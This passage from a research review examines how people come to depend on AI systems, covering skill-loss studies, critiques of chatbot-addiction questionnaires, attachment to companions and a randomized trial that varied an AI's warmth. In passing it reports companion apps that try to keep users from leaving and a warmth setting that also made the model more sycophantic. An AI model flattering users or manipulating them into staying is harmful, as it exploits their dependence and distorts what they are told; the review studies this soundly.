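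Feedback roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half. Both results only just reached statistical significance. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. Because feedback was randomly assigned, this is better evidence than the contrast between answer-seekers and hint-seekers. Still, the feedback might have helped by making people concentrate, whatever they asked the assistant for. People who received it also did not do much better than those who had never had AI.

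Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help instead. In their experiment, 124 people used logical clues to put six objects in order, before, during and after a period when some could buy hints from an AI. With practice, the number of objects placed correctly per minute rose by 1.95 in the group without AI, 1.66 in the group offered expensive hints and 1.32 in the group offered cheap ones. A difference as large as the one between the cheap-hints group and the group without AI would appear by chance about one time in ten. In the final phase, the cheap-hints group was as accurate as the others but took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for the group without AI. People who had bought hints did worse afterwards than people who hadn't, but that comparison has the same weakness as the one between answer-seekers and hint-seekers.

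### Learning at school and at work

Longer studies of people learning something new are more relevant to the trainee accountant. The best known is *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024), a trial with about a thousand high-school maths students. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better than the control group on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. Students whose version gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores were not detectably lower than the control group's. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this trial and similar research.

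The trial randomised which version students got, so it gives strong evidence that a chatbot's design affects what students learn. According to Knowledge at Wharton, students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned. A questionnaire asking them whether AI had weakened their maths would have missed the problem.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar effect among professionals. They asked software engineers to write code with Trio, a programming library that was new to them. Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, reports 52 participants, mostly in junior roles. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz straight afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but this could have been chance. The largest gap in quiz scores was on questions about finding and explaining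 errors in code, which engineers need to do to check what an AI system writes.

None of these engineers lost a skill, since they didn't know Trio to begin with. Some in the AI group scored well, mostly those who asked the assistant to explain things. Twelve who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40%. The engineers chose their own approach, so asking for explanations may not have caused the better scores.

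Other studies have tested people later, with mixed results. Fan reports that Barcaui gave 120 students a surprise test 45 days after they had studied, and that those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in the usual way. But in Contractor and Reyes's study of 211 people, access to an assistant raised scores on a supervised test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

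Studies of everyday use cover far more people but provide weaker evidence of causation. Trattner describes a study that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students over 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell. The study did not randomize who adopted AI or when, so its estimates depend on assumptions about how these students would have done without it. On a large learning platform, people spent less time on problems that AI could solve after ChatGPT came out. Their scores rose on unsupervised tests and fell on supervised ones. FutureEd reports that one of the researchers fears the same "cognitive surrender" in writing and science.

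Across these studies, AI almost always improves people's work while they have it, but its effect on what they can do afterwards ranges from clearly harmful to clearly helpful. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say which effect prevails in the population as a whole. The controlled studies are small and specific to their settings, while the companies with data on millions of users see the work those users produce but not what they could do alone.

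### Whether experienced doctors lose their skills

Studies of learners can show that AI prevents people from acquiring a skill, but researchers need to study people who already have a skill to find out whether AI erodes it. The main evidence on erosion comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen.

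Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for the procedure. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 such colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. If the AI caused this drop, doctors missed growths in some patients that they would have found a few months earlier.

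But the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never had access to AI. The patients might have differed between the periods, or something else might have changed at the centres. The result is a reason for concern, but it doesn't establish that AI caused the decline.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and 27.2% after it was taken away, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but most of that rise disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the procedures.

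Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the AI, and so were unlikely to lose skill by using it. It did not improve their detection rate, and some found its sound signal disturbing. The Norwegian trial also lacked a group that never had AI, so neither study provides the comparison the measure requires.

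### Trials of AI tutors

Developers can also build AI to teach, and several trials in 2026 tested whether it does. Their results range from substantial gains to almost none.

Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 junior secondary students in Sierra Leone. The researchers asked teachers to use Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. Scores improved by 0.258 standard deviations compared with the control group, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th.

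*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) followed students in 18 Tennessee middle schools over two years. Some practised maths on Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coaches students without giving them the answers. They gained 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about what earlier research would predict for Khan Academy without AI. But the typical student wrote to the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the sessions in which they had made a mistake. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how an AI tutor affects students who use it a lot.

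*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) found a gain of 0.33 standard deviations among British pupils who revised science with an AI tutor instead of in their usual way. However, 31% of the pupils who took the first test did not take the last one, and more dropped out of the control group than the AI group, which could have biased the result in either direction. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an entrance exam for American graduate schools. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains from tools that lecturers had set up for their own courses. Many of the tools coached students without giving away the answer.

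These trials show that AI use can leave people more capable, so a measure of dependence can't just count hours of use. They are weaker evidence that withholding answers helps, because they compared a tutor with ordinary teaching or with a human. Of the studies described here, only the one by Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some students a chatbot that supplied solutions and others one that supplied hints.

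A student can also learn a subject from an AI tutor and still depend on it to learn new material. She might do well in a chemistry exam without the tutor, then struggle when she has to learn the next topic from a textbook. To detect this, researchers would have to take the tutor away, give students new material and measure how much they learn alone.

### Practical dependence

The shopkeeper who sends invoices through an assistant has kept her skills, but she would have to rebuild her templates and customer list if the assistant failed. Practical dependence is how much worse off someone with intact skills would be after losing a system than if they had never adopted it. It comes from the effort and expense of switching to something else, and from the disappearance of the human or manual alternatives that people used before.

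Researchers could measure the time lost to switching by paying randomly chosen users to move to a rival product or back to manual work. They would record the time people spent moving files, rebuilding routines and correcting mistakes until they worked as fast as people who had used the alternative all along. Suppose the shopkeeper spends 12 hours re-entering customer details and templates, and then 5 extra minutes on each of her next 60 invoices, which adds 5 hours. She loses 17 hours in total.

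The same method can show how much of this dependence the company caused. If another group of shopkeepers could export their records in a standard format, re-entry might take one hour instead of 12, and their total would be six hours. The 11-hour difference would be induced dependence, because the company could have avoided it by designing the product differently.

To measure whether alternatives are disappearing, an investigator could list what people used before they adopted the system, then check each year which of those alternatives still exist, what they cost and how long they take to arrange. The shopkeeper's list might include a part-time bookkeeper or a paper invoice book. An office could count the employees who have done a task by hand in the past year. It could also switch the system off for a morning and record how much of the essential work still gets done. Outages and bans, which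 a later section covers, are unplanned versions of this test.

A comparison between users and non-users can miss this kind of loss. If most shops in a town replace their bookkeepers with AI, the bookkeepers will find other work, and a shop that never adopted AI can't hire one either. Both kinds of shop are equally worse off when something goes wrong, so comparing them shows no difference. Researchers would need to compare whole towns or industries that adopted AI at different times.

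### When a lost skill is a loss

People have given up many skills to tools without much regret. Few adults do long division by hand, and hardly anyone calls that harm, because a calculator is always within reach. So one objection to measuring dependence by testing people without AI is that a low score shows only that they have stopped practising a skill they no longer need.

Liu and colleagues reply that fractions and reading comprehension are foundations for other skills, so a child who relies on a machine for fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she never needs to add fractions as an adult. This is convincing for children, but the participants in the experiments were not schoolchildren. The reply gives little reason to worry about fractions for an adult who has finished with algebra.

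With adults, the value of a skill can be weighed against the effort of keeping it. Suppose the translator handles 1,000 pages a year and her AI system is down for 20 of them. Because she has lost her skill, she spends 10 extra minutes on each of those 20 pages, or 200 minutes a year. She could keep the skill by translating every fifth page herself, but even at her old speed, each of those 200 pages would take 20 minutes longer than with AI. That adds up to about 67 hours a year, so if time is all that matters, she should let the skill go.

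Losing a skill matters more when a person needs it to catch the system's mistakes. A calculator almost never gets a correctly typed sum wrong, so its users rarely need to check it. An AI translation of a medicine leaflet might contain a wrong dose that reads naturally, and a translator who has lost her skill might not notice. The harm from one such error could outweigh years of saved time. The loss also matters more when it harms other people, such as patients whose doctor has become less skilled and examines them without AI.

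A more radical objection to measuring unaided performance is that a tool can be part of its user's mind. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to a museum, he looks up the address, whereas Inga, a woman with an ordinary memory, remembers it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because it does for him what memory does for Inga. Testing Otto without his notebook would then be like testing Inga after disabling part of her brain. If an AI system can become part of someone's mind in the same way, testing them without it leaves out some of their own ability.

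Most chatbot use is not much like Otto's use of his notebook. Otto always has the notebook with him and trusts what is in it, and he accepted each fact before he wrote it down. A chatbot produces answers its user has never seen, and some of them are wrong. An assistant that stores someone's own notes and appointments is more like the notebook.

Where the argument works, it also makes losing the system more serious. Anyone who took Otto's notebook would be damaging his mind, and a company that can alter or withdraw an AI system could damage its users' minds in the same way. The argument therefore weakens the case for treating a poor unaided score as harm in itself, but strengthens the case for measuring practical dependence and for limiting what companies may do to dependent users.

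None of this helps much with people who never acquired the skill. An adult who stops doing mental arithmetic has some idea of what she is giving up and can relearn it if she misses it. A 12-year-old who lets a chatbot do her fractions doesn't know what she might want them for, and may not find out until she wants to study physics at 16.

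## The case against counting reliance as harm

Ines, the tax adviser who keeps an assistant open all day, scored 43 out of 56 on a dependence questionnaire, though her life may be going well. Critics of these questionnaires suspect that many high scorers are like her and are just making sensible use of a good tool or enjoying pleasant company.

### Whether "ChatGPT addiction" exists

In *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025) counted at least four scales for ChatGPT addiction, all based on the criteria for substance use disorder. They argue that nobody should call a behaviour addictive without convincing evidence of negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment (trouble managing work, study or relationships). They judged that research on chatbots had not produced robust evidence of this kind.

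A questionnaire alone can't show that people are addicted to chatbots. Suppose researchers assume that heavy chatbot use is like drug use, turn the signs of drug addiction into statements about chatbots, and find that a tenth of students agree with most of them. They have learned that some students often think about chatbots and miss them during an outage. To conclude that those students are addicted, the researchers would also need to establish construct validity, meaning that the questionnaire measures what it is named after. That would require outside evidence, such as a clinician's interview or a record of missed classes.

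The critics add that new technologies have often set off moral panics, especially when people adopted them suddenly. That history is a reason to ask for good evidence, but it doesn't show that the current concern is mistaken. They also worry that a dubious diagnosis will lead to needless treatment and excessive regulation. The closure of personas on Doubao and Qwen suggests that the worry about regulation is reasonable, since some users lost a companion they valued because of rules meant to protect them from dependence.

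Evidence of harm to individuals has grown since the paper appeared. The man with five virtual lovers slept badly and his work suffered, and some Reddit users in Shen and colleagues' study kept deleting and reinstalling an app. Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes another study of Reddit posts, in which teenagers reported similar struggles to quit. These accounts show that real cases exist, but not how common they are or whether they amount to a separate disorder.

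### An addiction to friends

Satchell, Fido and colleagues (2020), in *Development of an Offline-Friend Addiction Questionnaire (O-FAQ)*, showed how easily the usual method can classify people as addicted. They took statements from four questionnaires about social media, replaced "Facebook" or "social media" with "spending time with friends", and gave the resulting 37 statements to 807 people recruited mainly through British universities. One statement was "I become irritable if I am unable to spend time with friends". The Generative AI Dependency Scale has nearly the same statement about generative AI.

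The team then applied a rule that researchers often use for Facebook addiction. A person counted as addicted if they scored at least 3 out of 5 on just over half of the statements, where 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". By this rule, 558 people, or 69%, were addicted to their friends. When the team required a score of at least 3 on every statement, only five people, or 0.62%, qualified. Both results came from the same answers, so the difference was entirely due to the cut-off.

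The friend questionnaire also passed the checks that researchers use to defend serious questionnaires. Scores taken four weeks apart correlated at 0.72 to 0.86, and people who spent more hours with friends scored higher. High scorers also reported taking more risks with their health. Consistent results on the Generative AI Dependency Scale therefore don't show that it measures a real disorder.

However, the satire doesn't discredit every statement in these questionnaires. Participants averaged 3.34 on the statements about thinking of friends and wanting to see them, but 2.37 on those about disruption to their lives, such as neglecting a partner or damaging their studies. A student who strongly agreed that her social life was ruining her degree might well need help, whatever the problem was called. The scoring was flawed because it combined answers about disruption with answers about fondness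 and counted neutral answers as symptoms.

The objection applies most strongly to surveys that use agreement with a list of symptoms to estimate what percentage of people are addicted, and less to surveys that only compare average scores.

### Heavy use and harmful use

If statements about enthusiasm inflate the scores, researchers could separate them from statements about harm. *Addictive use of social media scales are not necessarily measuring problematic behavior* (2026) reports an attempt to do this with a common questionnaire on social media disorder, completed by 190,335 pupils (average age 13.5) in 40 countries. In most regions, a model with two groups of statements fitted the answers better than a model with one. Salience and tolerance formed a "peripheral" group, which had little or no connection with psychological problems, poor sleep or life satisfaction. The remaining "core" statements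 were associated with these outcomes, but only weakly.

The two-group model fit only slightly better than the single-group model, scoring 0.981 against 0.978 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. The stronger evidence against a total score is that salience and tolerance were such poor indicators of how the pupils were doing. The core statements also had weak results, so even the better half of the questionnaire is a poor guide to who is struggling.

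If the same division holds for chatbots, salience would be the weakest evidence of harm, yet it was the most common symptom of "addiction" in Shen and colleagues' Reddit posts, well ahead of conflict and relapse. It would also have been right to leave tolerance out of the Generative AI Dependency Scale, but the scale's three items on preoccupation would still raise the scores of people who are merely keen.

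### What young adults mean by "dependent"

The criticism so far is that scales count too many people, but Milton and colleagues found that they can also miss people who consider themselves dependent. The table gives the median answers of the 74 young adults who called themselves dependent and the 216 who didn't.

| Statement, paraphrased | Scale | Called themselves dependent | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
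| I become fully absorbed when using a chatbot | 1–4 | 3 | 1 |
| I always need chatbots to be available | 1–5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| I rely on chatbots too much | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I feel uneasy or upset when I can't use them | 1–4 | 2 | 1 |
| I couldn't bear to lose access | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |
| I am emotionally dependent on them | 1–5 | 1 | 1 |

The typical participant who described themselves as dependent agreed with only the first of these statements. Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship. When asked what they meant by dependence, participants described turning to a chatbot many times a day, saving effort, and handing over their learning or decisions. One programmer now mostly reviewed code instead of writing it, and felt their coding skills fading. Another participant felt "almost helpless" without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things alone.

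A critic could reply that these young adults use "dependent" loosely, to mean that they find chatbots convenient. Many of their answers fit this reading. They were also more enthusiastic about AI than the others and more likely to say they used it to improve their abilities. Milton and colleagues instead think the scales are at fault, because researchers borrowed them from work on addiction and so the questions don't cover fading skills or lost confidence.

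Each explanation could be true of some participants. Feeling that a skill is fading is weak evidence that it has faded, and only a test of unaided performance could show which participants were right. People who rated themselves more dependent did tend to score higher on these statements, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.50, so the scales could help researchers compare groups even if a high score is a poor test of who is dependent.

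One problem is that a measure's name often doesn't match its content. Dagnino and colleagues found that one study of "reliance" concerned emotional bonds and one study of "problematic use" concerned plagiarism and cheating, so they had to reclassify the measures by content before comparing results. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* argues that scales adapted from the symptoms of addiction may fail to distinguish emotional dependence from dependence on a useful tool, while scales about relationships may detect a strong bond without measuring dependence.

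### Whether people are truly attached to chatbots

The critics' doubts extend to companion apps, where "attachment" can suggest something more serious than fondness. In *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, Impram, Szabo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports their conclusion that these bonds can be personally meaningful, but that the studies do not establish either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. The reviewers instead describe a wide spectrum of involvement.

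In psychology, attachment originally described the bond between a child and their caregiver. *Human-AI attachment* sets out the classical account, in which an attachment figure comforts the person and gives them the confidence to explore, and the person seeks closeness and suffers when separated. The table applies these four functions to a chatbot.

| Function | A child with a parent | A user with a chatbot |
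|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Stays near the parent | Keeps returning to the same persona |
| Safe haven | Runs to the parent when frightened | Turns to the chatbot when upset |
| Separation distress | Cries when the parent leaves | Grieves when the company changes or closes it |
| Secure base | Explores the playground because the parent is there | Risks something difficult, such as joining a club, because the chatbot is there to return to |

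A survey that asks how close people feel to a chatbot can't establish all four functions of attachment. The secure base is particularly hard to show, because researchers would have to test whether the chatbot makes people bolder when they are away from it. In *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable*, an editorial on bonds with AI, Lakhan (2026) calls the evidence for this function tentative. Addiction is a separate claim that requires evidence of impaired control and harm, since someone can love an AI companion and miss it badly without experiencing either.

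Other researchers think the bonds are stronger than the review suggests. De Freitas, who led the study of companions that try to keep users from leaving, calls AI companions "hyper attachment objects" because they are always available, affirm the user and rarely reject anyone. A Harvard article about this work describes a study in which Replika users rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member. Users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. These ratings are good evidence that Replika users feel close to their companions, but they don't show that the companion serves as a secure base.

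A harm measure does not need to settle whether users are attached to AI companions in the psychological sense. The man with five virtual lovers slept badly either way. The lack of a secure base may also make these bonds more worrying. A parent who serves as a secure base helps the child go out into the world. A companion that offers comfort and causes pain at separation, but never helps its user go out, would bring the drawbacks of attachment without one of its main benefits.

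People with strong bonds to AI aren't generally unhappy, however. Lakhan describes an attachment scale that Kasturiratna and Hartanto tested on 1,259 people. Those who were more attached to AI tended to be more socially anxious, but they also tended to report more positive emotions and greater life satisfaction. Loneliness was related only to the part of the scale about using AI in place of human contact. These correlations don't show causation, but they suggest that researchers should ask what the bond replaces as well as how strong it is.

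### Why dependence can be good

Even accurate evidence of dependence would not settle whether it is harmful, because everyone depends on other people. In *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre argued that people need others' care in childhood, illness and old age, and learn to think for themselves only because others looked after them. On this view, a life without dependence is neither possible nor desirable.

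Dependence is also part of any close relationship. A widow would not be grieving if she had never met her husband, but few people would say that the marriage harmed her. She could have avoided the grief only by giving up the marriage or caring less about it. Distress at losing a chatbot therefore does not by itself prove that the chatbot was harmful.

The argument extends to tools. Suppose a blind man takes a job he can do only because an AI system describes images to him. If the service closed, he would lose his salary and perhaps his flat. He is more dependent than when he was unemployed, but far better off. Lakhan makes a similar point about companionship, which may be especially valuable to people who struggle to move around, communicate or find other support. Telling them to rely on friends instead is little help if they have no friends they can reach.

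There is also some evidence that companions give users what they want. In experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, a short session with a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person. *do ai companions make loneliness worse* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website, is the source for this summary. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners* describes a study in which some students who used a chatbot felt supported and less lonely, though they also worried about relying on it too much. Users in other studies valued being able to vent or practise a conversation.

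Relief after a short session is a real benefit, and a fair measure has to count it. But dependence develops over weeks or months, so a short session provides little evidence about it. Longer studies have linked heavier chatbot use with more loneliness, and the next section examines whether the chatbots cause it.

The comparison with marriage also leaves out who controls the thing a person depends on. A husband may fall ill or leave, but he doesn't usually earn more when his wife spends more time with him. A company can change an AI companion's personality or raise its price, and its income may grow as leaving becomes harder for users. People already consider control when they judge human relationships. They see nothing wrong with a woman relying on her husband for company, but they worry if he controls her bank account and discourages her from seeing friends. The ethical argument therefore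 rebuts the claim that dependence is always harmful, but it doesn't justify a company deepening dependence and then exploiting it.

Dependence on one source is also riskier than dependence on several. A woman who talks to a companion chatbot, her sister and two neighbours can lose any one of them and still have company. If she gradually stops seeing her sister and neighbours because the chatbot is easier, she may end up worse off even if she enjoys every evening. Counting the people she could call in a crisis would reveal this better than asking how fond she is of the chatbot.

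### The cost of missing real cases

Overlooking people who need help can be worse than calling healthy people ill, the harm that critics emphasise. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* describes early reports of vulnerable people whose psychiatric condition worsened during intensive chatbot use, including one person who developed psychosis for the first time. The evidence is sparse, and an emerging illness could itself cause the heavy use. Even so, a doctor who dismissed that use as an ordinary habit might miss a chance to catch the illness early.

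A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) compares chatbots with drugs that many people use without becoming addicted but that destroy the lives of others. The size of the second group is unknown for chatbots, but the comparison shows why a good result for the average user can't rule out serious harm to a few.

Every questionnaire misses some people who have a genuine disorder or flags some who don't, and this trade-off is worse when the disorder is rare. Suppose that 30 of every 1,000 chatbot users have a genuine disorder. The table compares two imaginary questionnaires. The sensitive one identifies 90% of the real cases but also flags 10% of everyone else. The strict one identifies half of the real cases and flags 1% of everyone else.

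| Result per 1,000 users | Sensitive questionnaire | Strict questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases found | 27 | 15 |
| Real cases missed | 3 | 15 |
| Other users flagged | 97 | about 10 |
| Share of flagged users with the disorder | 22% | about 60% |

A researcher who treated every user flagged by the sensitive version as addicted would report a prevalence of 12.4% when the true figure was 3%. Yet the same version would suit a clinic deciding whom to interview, because it would miss only three people and an unnecessary interview does little harm. For a decision that could do damage, such as closing someone's account, even the strict version would be wrong roughly four times in ten.

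Much of the disagreement between the critics and addiction specialists stems from this choice. Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues worry about diagnosis, treatment and regulation, where false alarms are harmful, while Shen and colleagues worry about people who can't stop and don't know where to get help. A short questionnaire followed by an interview would address both concerns better than diagnosing people by questionnaire alone or not asking them at all.

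### Which measures survive

Time spent is among the weakest measures. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* explains that similar amounts of use can reflect casual enjoyment, a little extra reassurance or a central role in managing emotions. Frequency was a slightly better measure than session length in Milton and colleagues' study. Self-described dependents typically used chatbots several times a day and the others several times a week, while session length did not clearly differ between the groups. But frequent use is part of what these dependent users meant by dependence, so it can't show that dependence harmed them.

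The table sets out how much of each measure is left after the criticism.

| Measure | Main objection | What it can still show |
|---|---|---|
| Hours or frequency of use | The same use can be helpful or harmful | Whom to ask further questions |
| Total score on a symptom scale | It mixes enthusiasm with harm | Rough differences between groups, but not the share of addicts |
| Strength of the bond | Strong bonds can be good for people | How much a user might grieve if the service closed |
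| Repeated failure to cut down | A person may have changed their mind for good reasons | Loss of control, if they still want to stop |
| Damage to sleep, work or relationships | Something else may have caused it | Harm, if researchers follow people over time and compare them with similar non-users |
| Unaided performance | The skill may no longer matter | Lost ability, if there is a proper comparison group |

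The most defensible measures concern control, consequences and ability, and each needs evidence beyond a single questionnaire. Dagnino and colleagues report that studies of cognitive reliance consistently find weaker skills and worse performance when AI is unavailable. These findings support counting reliance as harm better than symptom scales do, although the trials of AI tutors show that the effect depends on how a system teaches.

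For emotional dependence, Lakhan proposes measuring three things separately: how strong the bond is, how flexibly the person can adjust their use, and what happens to their mood and daily life. Someone might grieve when a favourite AI companion changes but still sleep, work and see friends as before. Another might neglect goals they care about to keep talking to a companion, and lose sleep for months. The first has a strong bond but no evident problem, while the second needs an assessment. That assessment might find that depression or a lack of other support explains the pattern better.

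Keeping the measures apart also prevents a circular result. If researchers define unhealthy attachment partly as losing sleep, they will inevitably find that unhealthily attached people sleep badly. Lakhan proposes measuring people's flexibility first and their sleep, missed responsibilities and social life later. The idea would be useful only if inflexibility predicted later trouble better than existing dependence scales, the strength of the bond and the person's earlier symptoms do.

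Lakhan also suggests an experiment to separate attachment to a companion from reliance on its abilities. Researchers would compare people using a familiar persona with people using an equally capable but unfamiliar assistant that had the same information about them. If users of the familiar persona found it harder to stop when they had something more important to do, convenience could not explain the difference. Even then, a preference for a familiar voice would not be a sign of illness, and researchers would still have to show that it led to problems later.

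## Do AI systems cause emotional dependence or attract people in need?

People who use chatbots most heavily tend to score highest for emotional dependence, and often for loneliness too. Chatbots may be making these people lonely and dependent, or lonely people may be seeking chatbots out, which is called reverse causation. Something else may also cause both the heavy use and the loneliness. For example, a man whose wife has just left him may be lonely and spend three hours a night on a companion app, but he might be just as lonely without the app.

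Part of the link between chatbot use and dependence also comes from how questionnaires measure dependence. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale, for example, asks whether people spend more and more time using chatbots, so heavy users will tend to score higher whatever chatbots do to them.

If companion apps only attract people who are already lonely, restricting the apps would take away a comfort without making those people less lonely. If the apps' design makes people dependent, changing the design would help. The evidence so far suggests both that lonely people turn to chatbots and that a warmer chatbot makes its users somewhat more attached to it.

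### Why one-off surveys can't settle it

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, where people chat with invented personas (*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, 2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2026). People who used chatbots mainly for companionship had lower wellbeing than people who used them mainly for other reasons. But among people with the same main reason, those who used chatbots more intensively had higher wellbeing. The researchers accept that unhappy people may be more likely to turn to a chatbot for company.

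Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to give companionship as their main reason for using the apps, which fits the idea that these apps attract people in need. The survey was done only once, so it can't show that loneliness got worse, despite the headline of Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026). The link between companionship use and lower wellbeing was also about as strong for people with large social circles as for people with small ones.

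*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports the opposite link in a survey of older people in Guangzhou. Those who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, although among users, the more emotionally dependent were lonelier. AI might help older people in Guangzhou and harm Character.AI users, or the kinds of people who start using it might differ between the two groups.

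Most research on AI dependence offers limited evidence about whether AI systems cause it. In *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, Yan (2026) reviewed 51 papers, of which 22 reported first-hand findings about users. Yan graded these 22 alone, rating 16 as weaker evidence about what causes what, six as moderate and none as strong.

### A trial that set an AI's warmth at random

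Researchers can rule out reverse causation by randomly assigning which chatbot each person uses. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, with 2,028 British adults chosen to match the population by age, gender and race. The researchers paid participants to talk to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They also randomly assigned whether participants discussed personal matters or government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

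The team controlled the model's warmth with a steering vector, a set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity while it writes. They trained the vector on thousands of pairs of replies, one written to build a relationship with the user and one written to avoid it. Adding the vector made the model joke, claim feelings and express interest in the user. Subtracting it made the model formal and impersonal. The team used five levels, from full strength subtracted to full strength added, in half-strength steps.

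Written instructions to be warm or cold would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked the AI to change its manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models barely changed.

The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones on scales from 0 to 100. The last row shows values from the end of the month, and the other rows show averages over the month.

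| What participants rated | Warm minus cold, in points |
|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 |
| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

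Lonely people were as likely to get a cold AI as a warm one, so these differences were due to the AI's design and not to reverse causation. But the vector that made the model warmer also made it more sycophantic, so participants may have been responding to flattery rather than warmth.

The warm AI's lead over the cold one in participants' ratings of how engaging they were shrank over the month, from 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation to 4 in the twentieth. Slightly more than half of the change came from people getting used to the cold AI, whose rating rose by 0.19 points per conversation. The warm AI's rating fell by 0.17 points per conversation, or only about 3 points in total. Developers often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, and Kirk and colleagues conclude that these reactions overestimate how much people will like a warm AI later.

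Sadness at the end of each week, by contrast, rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and participants felt less understood as the weeks passed. Both changes were faster among people with warmer models.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked when the model's warmth was at half strength, and people found the warmest model less appealing. The researchers compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. A rule against only the most effusive companions would therefore miss the designs that people become most attached to. The researchers also scored 100 commercial and open models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model scored 0.28 on their scale, where half strength is 0.5.

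### What four weeks did to wellbeing

Participants answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social contact before and after the month. The warm AI had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. The estimated effect was 0.00 standard deviations on emotional health (margin of error ±0.05) and 0.04 on social health (±0.06). The trial was large enough to rule out all but small average effects over four weeks. People felt slightly better straight after talking to a warm AI than after talking to a cold one, but this boost faded over the month.

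The topic had a small effect. People who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed policy. To find out whether this was harm or a missed benefit, Kirk and colleagues compared both groups with 1,506 people in a second study, who talked to the AI once and answered the questionnaires again a month later. Relative to them, the policy group had improved slightly and the emotional group had not changed. This suggests a missed benefit, but people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so they may have differed in other ways.

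The warm AI made people more attached without improving their health, but there is no evidence here that its warmth damaged the average person's life. These results would concern a prescriber more than an addiction specialist.

### From an odds ratio to one extra case in 23

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who wanted the AI more while liking it less, the pattern that Robinson and Berridge describe in drug addiction. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable each person found the AI, and wanting by how sad the person felt at the end of the week. They then estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month.

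| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.0% | 18.1% |

They describe the 23.0% as showing signals of dependency. The odds of showing this pattern (the number of people who showed it divided by the number who didn't) were 1.28 times as high with a warm AI as with a cold one.

To see what 1.28 means in people, we need the rate in the cold group, which was about 21% if we work back from the published results:

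1. Out of 100 people with a cold AI, 21 show the pattern and 79 don't, so the odds are 21 ÷ 79, or 0.266.
2. With a warm AI, the odds are 1.28 times as high, or 0.340.
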